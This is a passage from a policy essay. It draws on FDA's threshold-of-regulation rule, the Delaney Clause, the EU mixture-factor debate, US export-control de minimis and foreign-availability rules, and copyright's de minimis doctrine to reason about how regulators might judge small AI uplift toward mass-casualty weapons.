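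FDA started from cancer because tumours usually appear at lower doses than other kinds of harm. It looked at 477 chemicals that cause cancer in animals, and at the dose of each that gives cancer to half the animals tested. Researchers need such high doses because a risk of one in a million would never show up in a few dozen rats. Regulators usually estimate the risk at low doses by assuming that it falls in proportion to the dose, so a dose 500,000 times smaller carries a risk of one in a million. FDA concluded that most of the 477 chemicals would carry a lifetime risk below one in a million at 0.5 ppb.

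"Most" is a weaker standard than Munro's 95%, and some potent carcinogens would exceed the limit. FDA argues that an untested chemical is unlikely to be both carcinogenic and far more potent than a typical carcinogen. It openly acknowledges assuming that the 477 are representative of all carcinogens, including undiscovered ones.

If all 340 million Americans ate a chemical at this risk level throughout their lives, it would cause up to 340 cancers, or about four a year. An agency has been willing to call this level of risk negligible. By comparison, the hypothetical AI model with 1.1-fold uplift adds 100 deaths a year.

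FDA exempts one use of a chemical at a time, and the 0.5 ppb rule doesn't cap the total from all exempt uses. The agency did worry about totals when it set another cutoff for substances already allowed as food additives, whose use in packaging is exempt if it adds no more than 1% of the acceptable daily intake. When a commenter suggested that the 1% limit could be raised later, FDA replied that one substance might get several exemptions, each near the limit, and that people's intake of some additives was already close to the acceptable amount.

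Reports of uplift trials would be better if they treated null results the way FDA treats a chemical that a test fails to detect in food. FDA doesn't assume that the amount is zero. It bases its estimate on the smallest amount the test could have detected, so a company that uses a less sensitive test has a harder time showing that the chemical is safe. Reporting the Active Site trial's upper limit of 2.62-fold, instead of a null result, would follow the same principle.

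FDA also refused to let manufacturers decide whether a chemical qualifies for an exemption, because experts can disagree about the assumptions and companies would reach inconsistent answers. A company applies and a small team at the agency decides, whereas AI companies mostly make the equivalent decision about their own models. In a pilot, the agency's decisions took three or four months, compared with one or two years for a full review. The agency can withdraw an exemption if new evidence appears. It still publishes the exemptions in *Threshold of Regulation (TOR) Exemptions*, last updated in April 2026.

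### Chemicals that get no threshold

Toxicologists exclude metals, proteins, nanomaterials and organosilicon compounds from the method because Munro's data don't represent them, and the 5th percentile of one group of chemicals is weak evidence about a different group.

Other chemicals, including steroids, are excluded because of what toxicologists know about them. Some carcinogens, such as those resembling aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, are so potent that even the lowest threshold might not protect people. Dioxins and similar chemicals build up in the body, so tiny daily doses can add up to a large amount over the years.

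An excluded chemical needs its own assessment, but enough evidence can end a group's exclusion. EFSA used to exclude hydrazines, but More and colleagues report that only 2 of 57 would exceed a one-in-a-million cancer risk at the threshold for DNA-damaging chemicals. EFSA now lets assessors apply that threshold to hydrazines.

FDA's exclusion is broader. Its packaging rule denies an exemption to any chemical that has caused cancer in people or animals, however weakly, and to any chemical whose structure gives reason to suspect it would. FDA had little choice about the known carcinogens, because it had lost a court case over two cosmetic dyes.

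### Two dyes and an absolute ban

The Delaney Clause, a provision of American law, bars the FDA from approving a colour additive that it finds to "induce cancer in man or animal". In 1986 the agency nonetheless approved Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19 for externally applied cosmetics. Both dyes had caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists put the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in 9 million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued over the approvals.

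In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial. It noted that eating one peanut with the permitted amount of aflatoxin every 250 days carried a one-in-a-million risk, nine times that of the red dye. The court still ruled against FDA, "with some reluctance". Courts usually presume that an agency may ignore trivial matters, as in *Alabama Power*, but Congress can rule this out. It had done so here by requiring an automatic ban on colour additives found to cause cancer, while telling FDA to weigh the safety evidence for every other hazard.

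The court also found that one common reason for ignoring trifles, saving an agency's time, didn't apply. FDA had already reviewed the animal tests and risk assessments, so an exemption saved it no work. Similarly, a company that runs a long uplift trial and then calls the result negligible may have other good reasons for doing so, but it can't claim to be avoiding an expensive investigation.

An absolute ban made some sense to Congress in 1960. Officials had testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a carcinogen, and several members thought that colours in food and cosmetics had almost no value. Congress also expected to change the law if the science improved. But the ban could make people less safe. The court gave the example of a manufacturer that, because of the ban, switches from a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of one in 20 million to a dye that is toxic in another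 way, with a risk of one in 10 million.

The clause still applies. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye had caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism behind those cancers doesn't occur in humans.

Together with the packaging rule, the ban also gives manufacturers a reason not to test their chemicals. An untested packaging chemical can get an exemption at 0.5 ppb even though it might turn out to cause cancer. Once somebody shows that it does, FDA can't exempt it even at a thousandth of that amount. An AI law that was strict about demonstrated uplift and lenient about untested models would likewise discourage companies from running trials.

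A Delaney Clause for AI would ban nearly all capable models if it covered any measurable uplift towards a CBRN weapon, since even a good chemistry tutor helps a little. Congress could accept an absolute rule for dyes because it thought people could easily do without them. That reasoning might support an absolute rule for a few kinds of answer with almost no legitimate use, such as a complete plan for an attack. A company could block those answers without calculating how much each one adds to the risk.

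### Adding up doses

People are exposed to many chemicals at once. The default method for estimating their joint effect is dose addition, which treats each chemical as a stronger or weaker version of the others. Under this method, half the safe dose of one chemical plus half the safe dose of another counts as one full safe dose.

The hazard index applies this idea to any number of chemicals:

hazard index = (exposure 1 ÷ safe dose 1) + (exposure 2 ÷ safe dose 2) + …

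A total above 1 is a reason for concern, and a rule that keeps the index at or below 1 is an aggregate cap. In the invented example below, each exposure is below its own safe dose, but the index is 1.40.

| Chemical | Exposure | Safe dose | Share of safe dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| D | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| E | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.40 |

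An experiment on chemicals that mimic the hormone oestrogen showed why the total dose matters. In *Something from "nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) tested eight of them, including bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, on yeast cells engineered to respond to oestrogen. They mixed the chemicals in proportion to their potency so that none would dominate. The mixture had a substantial effect, although each chemical was well below its own no-effect concentration and below the concentration that would produce 1% of the maximum response.

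Dose addition predicted the response to the mixture very well, but adding up the separate effects of the eight chemicals gave much too low a figure. This can happen if the effect rises faster than the dose. Suppose the effect grows with the square of the dose, and one dose has an effect of 0.5%, too small for the experiment to detect. Eight such doses together have 64 times the effect, or 32%, but adding eight effects of 0.5% gives 4%.

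A no-effect dose may therefore be one whose effect the study was too small to detect. This experiment alone couldn't show that ordinary mixtures are dangerous, because the eight chemicals all act on the same receptor and yeast cells are very different from a human body. Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues (2025), in *Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial*, cite a later study in which 15 pesticides and phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) caused malformations in rats, although each was below its own no-effect dose and they worked by different mechanisms. Chemicals sometimes strengthen or weaken each other's effects, but Backhaus and colleagues report that only about 5% of mixture experiments departed much from the standard predictions.

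### Europe's argument over a mixture factor

The hazard index is easy to calculate for a known list of chemicals. But a regulator deciding whether to allow one more chemical doesn't know what else people will be exposed to, and the chemical's manufacturer knows even less. REACH, the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals, mostly avoids the problem by assessing each substance separately.

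In 2020 the European Commission proposed a simple remedy, a mixture allocation factor. Regulators would divide the exposure they allow for each chemical by a fixed number. With a factor of 5, exposure to each chemical could be at most a fifth of its safe dose. In the example above, manufacturers would have to reduce exposure to A, B and C to 0.20 of each one's safe dose, while D and E could stay as they were. The hazard index would fall from 1.40 to 0.70.

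That is a larger cut than necessary, since a limit of 0.30 for each chemical would have brought the total to 1. But the same factor would be too weak for ten chemicals that each use 0.19 of their safe dose, because their total would be 1.9 and no dose would have to be reduced. The right factor depends on how many chemicals there are and how unequal their shares are. Backhaus and colleagues say that the values under discussion range from 5 to 100, and suggest starting at 5 and revising it as data come in.

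Opponents make two scientific arguments. Some toxicologists hold that chemicals below their individual limits can't cause harm together unless they act in the same way, but the rat study is hard to reconcile with this. Others say that existing safety factors are large enough to cover mixtures. Backhaus and colleagues reply that regulators designed those factors for the uncertainties about single chemicals, and that the factors barely cover even those. They also cite a study of declining sperm quality in which people's combined exposures exceeded the acceptable total by 5 to 100 times.

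Cefic's *Action 6* (2025), from the European chemical industry's trade association, argues that the vast majority of monitored mixtures pose no environmental concern, and that the factor would burden companies without effectively addressing combined exposure. Even if the first claim is right, the dangerous minority of mixtures could still do a lot of harm. The claim does suggest that a uniform factor would restrict some chemicals that occur mainly in harmless mixtures. A regulator could avoid this by assessing actual mixtures if it knew what was in them. But according to Backhaus and colleagues, more than 90% of the toxic effects found in samples of water, blood and tissue may come from unidentified chemicals.

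Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Luxembourg backed the factor in December 2024, and Rudén (2025), in *European Researchers Urge Introduction of the Mixture Assessment Factor (MAF) in REACH*, wrote to the Commission in favour of it on behalf of 250 scientists. It was supposed to be part of a full revision of REACH, which the Commission kept postponing. The Commission's scrutiny board rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a full revision, as National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports. The German chemical industry welcomed the decision, according to SCI's *EU REACH regulation*.

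European law doesn't currently require a mixture factor, but the Commission can still amend REACH's technical annexes without a full revision. The law firm Keller and Heckman (2026) told clients in June that there would be no mixture factor. Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, is less sure, because in August the Commission's environment department publicised the proposal by Backhaus and colleagues. The European Commission (2026), in *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures*, leaves room for later amendments but expects no major changes soon.

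### A reference set for uplift

To copy Munro's method, AI evaluators would need a large set of models with known effects, but few uplift results are public. Anthropic's planning trial gave ratios for three models, Amazon tested one, and Active Site tested several together. These trials used different tasks and scoring methods, so nobody can put their results on one scale.

Estimating a low percentile also requires a lot of data. A random sample needs 59 results for 95% confidence that the lowest is below the true 5th percentile. At METR's suggested rate of two in-depth trials a year, collecting that many would take about 30 years if each trial tested one model.

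The main problem is that an uplift trial never reaches the point of harm, and more trials wouldn't solve it. Toxicologists find a no-effect dose by giving some animals enough to make them ill, but nobody can increase an AI model's help until an attack occurs. A low percentile of the uplift from past models would measure only how much the least helpful models helped, not whether that help was harmless.

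Past technologies provide only weak evidence for a safe dose of uplift. Search engines, online courses and digitised scientific journals all made dangerous knowledge easier to find, and no biological attack that killed 100,000 people followed, so one might treat their uplift as a dose with no observed effect. But 25 years without such an attack are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly chance of up to 12%, which would mean 12,000 expected deaths a year. These technologies also spread over the same years, so together they provide roughly one observation.

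The set would also go out of date. FDA's assumption that its 477 carcinogens represent the undiscovered ones is uncertain, but the potency of old chemicals is at least some guide to that of new ones. AI models, by contrast, are changing in a known direction. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid mistakes that had held back novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, so a threshold based on the older models could be too lenient for the newer ones.

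A more modest use of a reference set would be to help evaluators predict the results of uplift trials from automated exams. Toxicologists similarly use a chemical's structure, which is cheap to examine, to predict the results of expensive animal tests. For each model in a trial, evaluators would record its exam score and its uplift, then find the score below which almost every model had less uplift than an agreed margin. Including several older and weaker models in each trial would build the set faster. Companies could then use this evidence to excuse weak models from trials.

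### Capabilities to exclude

An AI version of the toxicologists' exclusion list would start with capabilities that the trials don't cover. Nearly all the human evidence concerns people who ask a chatbot for advice. We can learn little from it about a model that works for days by itself, or about one that scientists trained on biological data instead of ordinary text.

The counterpart of an extremely potent carcinogen is help with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people in a single attack, above all contagious diseases. Suppose malicious groups make five attempts a year and each success would kill a million people. Raising the success rate by 0.002 percentage points would then add 100 expected deaths a year. No trial could detect that increase, so a finding of no uplift should never be enough to clear a model of this danger.

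Published model weights resemble chemicals that build up in the body. Users can retrain them or combine them with better tools, so uplift that is small at release may grow later, when their developer can no longer recall the weights.

As with chemicals, models on this list should get a full assessment, not a ban. Anthropic already similarly gives the stricter safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4 without waiting for a trial. All the leading models would probably be on the list, so the threshold would mainly save work on smaller ones. That would still be useful, since toxicologists also use their threshold to save time on minor exposures.

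### Why rare successes have no safe dose

Many poisons have a safe dose because the body can repair a little damage. Similarly, if an individual attacker's plan has five fatal flaws and the model fixes one, the plan still fails. This doesn't show that small uplift is always harmless.

This doesn't hold for a large group of attackers, because a few will already be close to succeeding. Suppose that attackers' skill follows a bell curve, and only the top 0.2% are good enough to succeed. A tool raises everyone's skill slightly, by 3.5% of a standard deviation. The success rate rises from 0.2% to 0.22%, the same 1.1-fold uplift as in the earlier example. The tool changes the outcome for only about one attacker in 4,300, yet on that example's other assumptions it adds more than 100 expected deaths a year.

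Small amounts of help can also combine as the eight chemicals did. If ten such tools each add the same amount of skill, the success rate rises to 0.57%, a 2.8-fold uplift. Adding up their separately measured effects would give only 0.43%. The example assumes that the tools aren't substitutes for one another, as ten similar chatbots would be.

Rare attacks therefore have more in common with cancer than with ordinary poisoning. For a carcinogen, FDA chooses a risk that it is willing to accept, one in a million over a lifetime, and works back to the dose, rather than looking for a dose with no effect. Deriving an uplift margin from a tolerated number of deaths would follow the same logic.

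Working back is harder for uplift because nobody knows the shape of the curve. Cancer researchers test at high doses and assume that risk falls in proportion to dose, which most regulators regard as cautious. The equivalent for uplift is to run a trial on a task that many people can do and extrapolate to one that almost nobody can. On the same bell curve, help that raises the success rate on an easier task from 30% to 43% would raise it on a hard task from 0.2% to 0.57%. The ratio on the easier task is 1.4, half the ratio on the hard one, but the difference is 13 percentage points, about 35 times as large. Applying the easier task's ratio to the hard task would therefore underestimate the danger, while applying its difference would greatly overestimate it. Testing the same people on tasks of several difficulty levels could show which assumption is closer to the truth.

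## Export controls: content percentages and foreign availability

American export law bases its de minimis threshold on price, while air regulators and toxicologists try to tie their cutoffs to harm. The law also has a procedure for lifting a restriction when buyers can get the same thing elsewhere, which is the closest legal counterpart to asking what an AI model adds to the help people already have.

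The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricts exports of goods, software and technology with possible military uses. It can also restrict foreign products that contain controlled American parts, but usually only if those parts exceed a certain share of the product's value. BIS's *Part 734* sets that share at 25% for most destinations and 10% for the most restricted ones, such as Iran and Cuba. For some products, any amount of the relevant American content is enough.

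Suppose a German company sells a machine for $1,000 that contains $180 of controlled American parts, or 18% of its value. That share is below the cutoff for a buyer in India but above the cutoff for a buyer in Iran, so the American parts bring only the Iranian sale under BIS's rules. Even that sale may not need a licence, depending on the type of machine and the buyer. If the company needs no licence for a destination anyway, it can skip the calculation, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*.

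The American parts count as controlled only if exporting them separately to the destination country would require a licence. The same machine can therefore have $180 of controlled content for Iran and much less for India. The company calculates the amount itself.

The Treasury Department's sanctions rule on re-exports sets a separate limit for Iran. It requires controlled parts to make up less than 10% of a product's value, whereas the Commerce Department's rule allows 10% or less. A $1,000 machine with exactly $100 of controlled parts would therefore pass Commerce's test but fail Treasury's.

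### Percentages without a stated reason

BIS's regulation gives no reason for choosing 25% or 10%, and an official explanation is hard to find elsewhere. A stricter limit for more dangerous destinations is sensible, but that doesn't explain why the ordinary limit is 25% rather than 15% or 40%. One plausible motive for having a limit at all is that foreign manufacturers would stop buying American parts if a single one put their whole product under American law. Avoiding those lost sales would be an economic reason for a limit, and it wouldn't show that a product with 24% American content is harmless.

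Value is a poor measure of how much a part matters. A $20 American chip might be essential to a $50 million machine for making semiconductors but account for only 0.00004% of its price. The percentage also depends on everything else in the product. If the German company put the same $180 of parts into a machine that sells for $1,800, the parts' share would fall to 10% and no longer exceed the cutoff for Iran, even though Iran would receive the same American parts. Easy marks in a rubric dilute Anthropic's uplift ratio in the same way.

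BIS deals with this partly by setting the threshold at zero for things it considers especially important. These include:

- American encryption technology used in foreign encryption technology
- some American jet-engine technology, even if foreign engineers only consulted it
- American military parts in products going to countries under an American arms embargo, including China
- American chips in certain chipmaking machines going to those countries

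For one type of chipmaking equipment, the zero threshold doesn't apply if the country that exports the machine has its own control on it. BIS can be more lenient there because the exporting country is checking the sale.

A second gap is that BIS doesn't count technology or source code used to design or produce a foreign product as part of its content. A foreign factory could use American software to design a chip and American machines to make it, and the chip would contain no American content. The foreign direct product rule covers this case. It puts certain foreign products under American control if they were produced directly from specified American technology or software, or if they come from a plant, or a major piece of plant equipment, that was made with such technology.

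The State Department's separate rules on arms exports set no minimum percentage for American content. If a foreign aircraft contains even one covered American military component, its maker generally needs American permission to sell it on. Lawyers call this the "see-through" rule because officials look through the aircraft to the part inside. The Commerce Department is more lenient with the military items it regulates. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* set a 25% threshold for most of them, but 0% for countries under an arms embargo.

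With these fixes, regulators consider what the part is, how the product was made and where it is going, rather than adjusting the percentage to make it a better measure of importance.

### Proving that buyers can get it elsewhere

A ban on American exports achieves little if the buyer can get an equally good product from somebody else. BIS's *Part 768* therefore lets exporters argue "foreign availability" to have a control lifted or a refused licence approved. The claim has to meet four criteria:

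- The item is available in fact, because the country makes it or can get it from a third country.
- The source is outside American jurisdiction.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For an adversary, this means enough to meet its military needs.
- The quality is comparable, including the item's function, performance and service life.

The exporter starts the foreign availability case and has to support it with credible evidence, such as sales receipts, shipping documents, operating manuals or a sample of the foreign product. One piece is seldom enough. BIS also gathers evidence, including intelligence and an analysis of the country's military needs. The Secretary of Commerce then decides, normally within four months, and BIS publishes the result.

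An exporter who argues that a control is futile is expected to identify another supplier and show that it can deliver. This is a higher standard than EPA met when it argued that cutting American power plant emissions would be futile because other countries also pollute.

Even if a claim meets all four criteria, the President can keep the control for six months on national security grounds. The government must use that time to negotiate with the supplier's government to cut off the supply. The President can extend the period by up to 12 months if the talks are making progress. If they fail, BIS has to lift the control.

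The regulation also guards against small exceptions adding up. If BIS refuses a licence, the exporter can still win approval for that particular shipment, but the procedure isn't meant to undo a control by "incrementally providing a country with amounts that, taken together," would be sufficient. For example, if a country's army needs 1,000 machines, ten approvals for 100 machines each would meet the whole need.

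The argument for borrowing BIS's foreign availability criteria can't be based on their track record. The regulation doesn't include data on how often foreign availability claims succeed, and a public tally is hard to find. Much of the text is also left over from the Cold War. It still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO members, as "controlled countries", and has BIS consult COCOM, a Western export control group that dissolved in 1994.

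### The strongest open model as a reference point

In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS applied similar reasoning to AI. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models (those whose developers haven't published the weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, which covered only the most advanced ones. BIS explained that the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world and that such models were available from foreign sources, so controlling them would be "ineffective".

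BIS left published weights uncontrolled because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. According to the rule's introduction, a closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model would also need no licence. Anyone who wanted a dangerous model could download the open one and would have no reason to steal a weaker one.

The binding text bases its test on training operations instead of capability. An exporter would first identify the most advanced open model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". It would then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that would be exempt. The law firm ArentFox Schiff observes in *The Parting Blow* that this would have let the threshold "float upwards"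 as developers published stronger models. The exemption made no difference at first, because BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose matching the best open model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A company with efficient secret methods might train a model more capable than the open one with only 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and it would be exempt under the binding text. Another company might use 4 × 10²⁶ operations, end up with a model weaker than the open one, and still need a licence, despite the assurance in the introduction. The first case was a realistic worry, since BIS noted that closed developers had secret methods for getting more capability from the same amount of computing.

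To give exporters certainty, BIS also specified that the threshold, measured in training operations, should not fall as training methods improve. Suppose new published methods are three times as efficient, so matching the same open model takes only 1 × 10²⁶ operations. The threshold would stay at 3 × 10²⁶. A company could use the new methods to train a model with 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, almost three times what it would need to match the open model, and the model would still be exempt.

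Benchmarks of general ability are also a weak guide to uplift, because two models with the same average score might differ greatly in how well they help a novice with laboratory work. Any developer anywhere could have raised the threshold for everybody by publishing a strong model, even an unsafe one. The rule's logic was sound for one company deciding about one weaker model, but the rule put no limit on how dangerous the reference model could become. BIS said only that the government would keep monitoring the risks from open models and consider what to do if those risks grew.

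BIS also had to decide when a modified open model becomes a new model. It exempted modified versions unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, so the rule is inconsistent on this number as well. BIS calls the exempt amount of training "relatively small" but doesn't explain why it chose 25%.

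Another provision, similar to the foreign direct product rule, applied to models trained on text that another model had written. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished text from a single model, the developer had to count the operations that produced that text. If the earlier model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train that model as well. This prevented a company from understating the computation behind a powerful model by first building a more powerful one and then copying its abilities.

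The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before companies had to start complying, so the reference point was never tested in practice. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, marks the rule as "now defunct". BIS has since returned to controlling chips and access to them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

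### Adding up owners and shipments

The Treasury keeps a list of people and companies that Americans may not do business with. A listed person could get around this by buying through an unlisted company, so the Treasury also restricts any company in which listed parties' combined ownership is 50% or more. If three listed people own 20%, 20% and 15% of a company, the restrictions apply because their shares total 55%, although none of them owns half.

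Adding the shares together makes it harder to avoid the rule by dividing ownership among friends, but the cutoff is still abrupt. If one of the three owners sold six percentage points to an unlisted relative, the total would fall to 49% and the rule would no longer cover the company. The 50% cutoff at least has an understandable basis, since owners with half the shares can usually control a company or block its decisions.

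Until September 2025, restrictions on companies on the Commerce Department's own lists didn't automatically cover the companies those companies owned. That month, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties owned by 50% or more, alone or together. The law firm Fenwick notes that this caused difficulties for businesses that couldn't easily find out who owned their customers. Anyone trying to add up contributions from several AI developers would face the same problem.

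The rule was in force for six weeks. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) reports that BIS suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, so the suspension isn't evidence that adding up ownership shares failed. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

The AI diffusion rule limited how much chip performance many foreign buyers could each receive per year under a licence exception, to the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The limit applied to the total a buyer received from all exporters under the exception. Before each sale, the buyer had to certify that the shipment wouldn't take it over the limit.

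This solved an information problem, because each exporter knows only its own sales while the buyer knows its total purchases. Buyers could lie, but exporters also had to send the certificates to BIS, which could compare them. No one can expect an attacker to certify how much help he has already had from other chatbots, so a cap on uplift would need another source of information, such as developers sharing reports of suspicious accounts.

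BIS also capped the computing power that approved data centre companies could install in each country. It estimated the size of the chip cluster needed to train the most advanced models, and set the caps to lag that estimate by about 12 months. The caps would have risen eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. This is a moving baseline, but BIS published the timetable in advance and explained the lag. The caps also didn't rise automatically whenever a competitor did something riskier, as the open-weight threshold could.

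### Testing a claim that help is already available

A part's contribution to a machine can be measured as a percentage of the machine's price, but an attack plan has no equivalent total against which to measure a model's uplift. A model might write 5% of the words in a plan, and those words might correct the plan's only fatal error.

The foreign availability criteria are more useful. Developers often argue that a model adds little because people can get the same help elsewhere. Company policies that refer to competitors' models and AI statutes that exclude publicly available information both depend on claims like this. The four criteria turn the claim into questions that somebody can check:

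| Criterion | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Available in fact | Can the attackers in question get this help now, despite filters and account checks? |
| Independent source | Does it come from somebody else, and not from a copy of the developer's own model? |
| Sufficient quantity | Can they get enough of it to complete an attack? |
| Comparable quality | Do people succeed about as often with the alternative? |

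Many claims would fail the first test. A competitor's model may be just as capable in biology, but if its filters block the dangerous answers, attackers can't easily use it. Similarly, for sales to friendly countries, BIS ordinarily doesn't count an item as available if the buyer would need a licence from another government that cooperates on export controls.

The second question matters because developers can copy one another's models by training on the models' answers. If a rival's model got its abilities from the developer's own model, the developer has partly created the alternative it cites. BIS asks exporters for similar information, including how much of the foreign product is based on American technology.

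Quantity depends on whether the help lasts, not on the number of copies, since anyone can copy published weights without limit. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers, so an alternative that blocks the account after one isn't a reliable substitute. An attacker missing only one fact might get it before being blocked, so the developer would have to say which kind of attacker its claim covers.

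Comparable quality is the hardest criterion to establish. A textbook may contain the same facts as a chatbot, but a novice can't ask it why an experiment failed. To test whether quality is comparable, researchers would give one group the new model and another the best available alternative, instead of comparing the new model only with a search engine. They would also need an equivalence margin, because "comparable" doesn't specify how large a difference is acceptable, and small differences can matter. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 0.4% with the best open model and 0.5% with the new one. At five attempts a year and 100,000 deaths per success, the new model adds 500 expected deaths a year.

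Export law also leaves the decision on an exporter's claim to the Secretary of Commerce, just as FDA decides companies' claims about packaging chemicals. An AI company that finds its own model no worse than a competitor's is both making the claim and deciding it. The AI diffusion rule separated these roles less than the older procedure did, because it let developers classify their own models using official guidance.

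The criteria don't work when two companies offer the same dangerous help, because each would pass all four tests by pointing to the other, and neither would act. The President's power to keep a control in place during negotiations suggests a solution. A regulator could require the first company to keep its safeguards for up to 18 months while the regulator pressed the second to add its own. If the second company agreed, the help would no longer be available from either.

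This wouldn't work for published weights, which nobody can recall. Someone who releases a weaker model after a dangerous one is already public has a much better case that restricting the weaker model would be futile. But under export law, exporters can't use that argument against every control. The foreign availability procedure covers only national security controls, and BIS controls many chemicals and much biological equipment on separate grounds, to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. An exporter can't use the procedure to have those controls lifted, even if a foreign company sells the same equipment.

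## Copyright: trivial copying and widespread copying

In American copyright law, judges decide whether copying is trivial by asking whether an average audience would recognise what the defendant took, not by applying a fixed percentage. If the audience wouldn't, the copying is de minimis and doesn't infringe. More substantial copying may still be lawful as "fair use", but judges then also have to consider what would happen if many people did the same thing, which is the more useful question for AI.

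### Three notes and a poster

A leading example of the audience test is *Newton v. Diamond* (2004), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The hip-hop group Beastie Boys had looped six seconds of a recording by the jazz flutist James Newton, so that the sample appeared over forty times in versions of one song. The group had paid the record company $1,000 for the recording but hadn't asked Newton, who owned the copyright in the written composition. The court therefore had to ignore everything distinctive about Newton's playing and consider only the score, which in those six seconds has three sung notes over one held note.

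The court ruled that an average audience wouldn't recognise Newton's work as a composer in those notes. The sample was about 2% of the recording and no more important than any other part of the piece.

The court did not count the forty repetitions against the Beastie Boys. It compared the sample with Newton's whole piece, not with the new song, because otherwise someone could copy a large part of a work and avoid liability by adding enough material of his own. Export law does let manufacturers dilute a machine's American content this way, by adding foreign parts.

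In *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television, Inc.* (1997), the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, added up repeated uses. A television comedy had decorated a church hall with a poster of a quilt by the artist Faith Ringgold. The poster appeared nine times, for 1.86 to 4.16 seconds each time and 26.75 seconds in total. In the longest shot, viewers could see at least 80% of it, slightly out of focus. The court found this more than de minimis. As a guide, it used the royalty rules for public television, under which even a background picture normally earns its owner a fee.

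The two courts' treatment of repetition can be reconciled, because several glimpses of a poster help a viewer recognise it, while hearing three ordinary notes forty times doesn't help a listener identify who wrote them.

### The split over sampling

In *Bridgeport Music, Inc. v. Dimension Films* (2005), the Sixth Circuit removed the minimum amount of copying needed to infringe copyright in a sound recording, writing, "Get a license or do not sample." A rap song had used two seconds of a guitar riff, lowered in pitch and looped. The trial judge had found that even listeners who knew the work of George Clinton, the funk musician behind the original, wouldn't recognise it, but the Sixth Circuit ruled that this didn't matter.

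The court relied mainly on the wording of the statute, but it also gave practical reasons. The rule is easy to enforce, and nobody samples by accident. Licences should also stay affordable, because the owner can't charge more than it would cost a musician to replay the riff in a studio.

The Ninth Circuit rejected this reading of the statute in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016). The alleged sample was a single 0.23-second horn chord in Madonna's "Vogue". The plaintiff's own expert had listened for copied passages and misidentified what the producer had sampled, so the court concluded that an ordinary audience would do no better. According to Musicologize's *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films*, the two courts' disagreement was still unresolved in 2026, so whether a sample infringes can depend on which circuit's law applies.

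The Ninth Circuit also explained that recognition matters because copyright protects an artist's chance to earn money from the public's liking for the work. If the public doesn't recognise the borrowing, the copier hasn't benefited from the artist's expression. On this reasoning, a thousand unrecognisable samples from a thousand songs still take nothing that the law protects. But each small amount of uplift can increase expected deaths, even when nobody could detect the increase.

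The Sixth Circuit's rule would suit AI only where the practical reasons for it also apply. A developer can block requests for a complete attack plan with little inconvenience to honest users, much as a musician can replay a riff instead of sampling it. But a musician always knows when they are sampling, whereas a developer may not know that its model's explanation of ordinary chemistry is helping an attacker.

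### How much somebody copied, not how little they used it

In the Ninth Circuit's *Bell v. Wilmott Storage Services, LLC* (2021), a travel website's server held a complete copy of a photograph of the Indianapolis skyline. The company hadn't known it was there, and people could reach it only by typing its exact address or running a reverse image search, which is how the photographer found it. He had already filed more than 100 lawsuits over the picture.

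The trial judge dismissed the claim as a merely technical violation, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. The de minimis test measures how much of a work somebody copied, so copying all of it can't be de minimis, however few people see the copy. The company could still argue fair use.

This rule is too strict for uplift, because a dangerous answer that no attacker obtains adds no deaths. The facts are still a useful warning to developers, because attackers will search for a dangerous answer as deliberately as the photographer searched for his picture, even if ordinary users never come across it.

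### The heart of the book

Judges also consider the importance of the copied material. In 1979 *The Nation*, an American magazine, obtained the unpublished memoirs of former president Gerald Ford and quoted about 300 words in an article on his pardon of Richard Nixon. The quotations would have filled roughly one page of the 655-page typescript. An appeals court called the amount "infinitesimal".

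The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1985 in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises*, agreeing with the trial judge that the magazine had taken "essentially the heart of the book". The passages made up at least 13% of the article, and *The Nation*'s editor had chosen them because they were among the most powerful in the chapters on the pardon.
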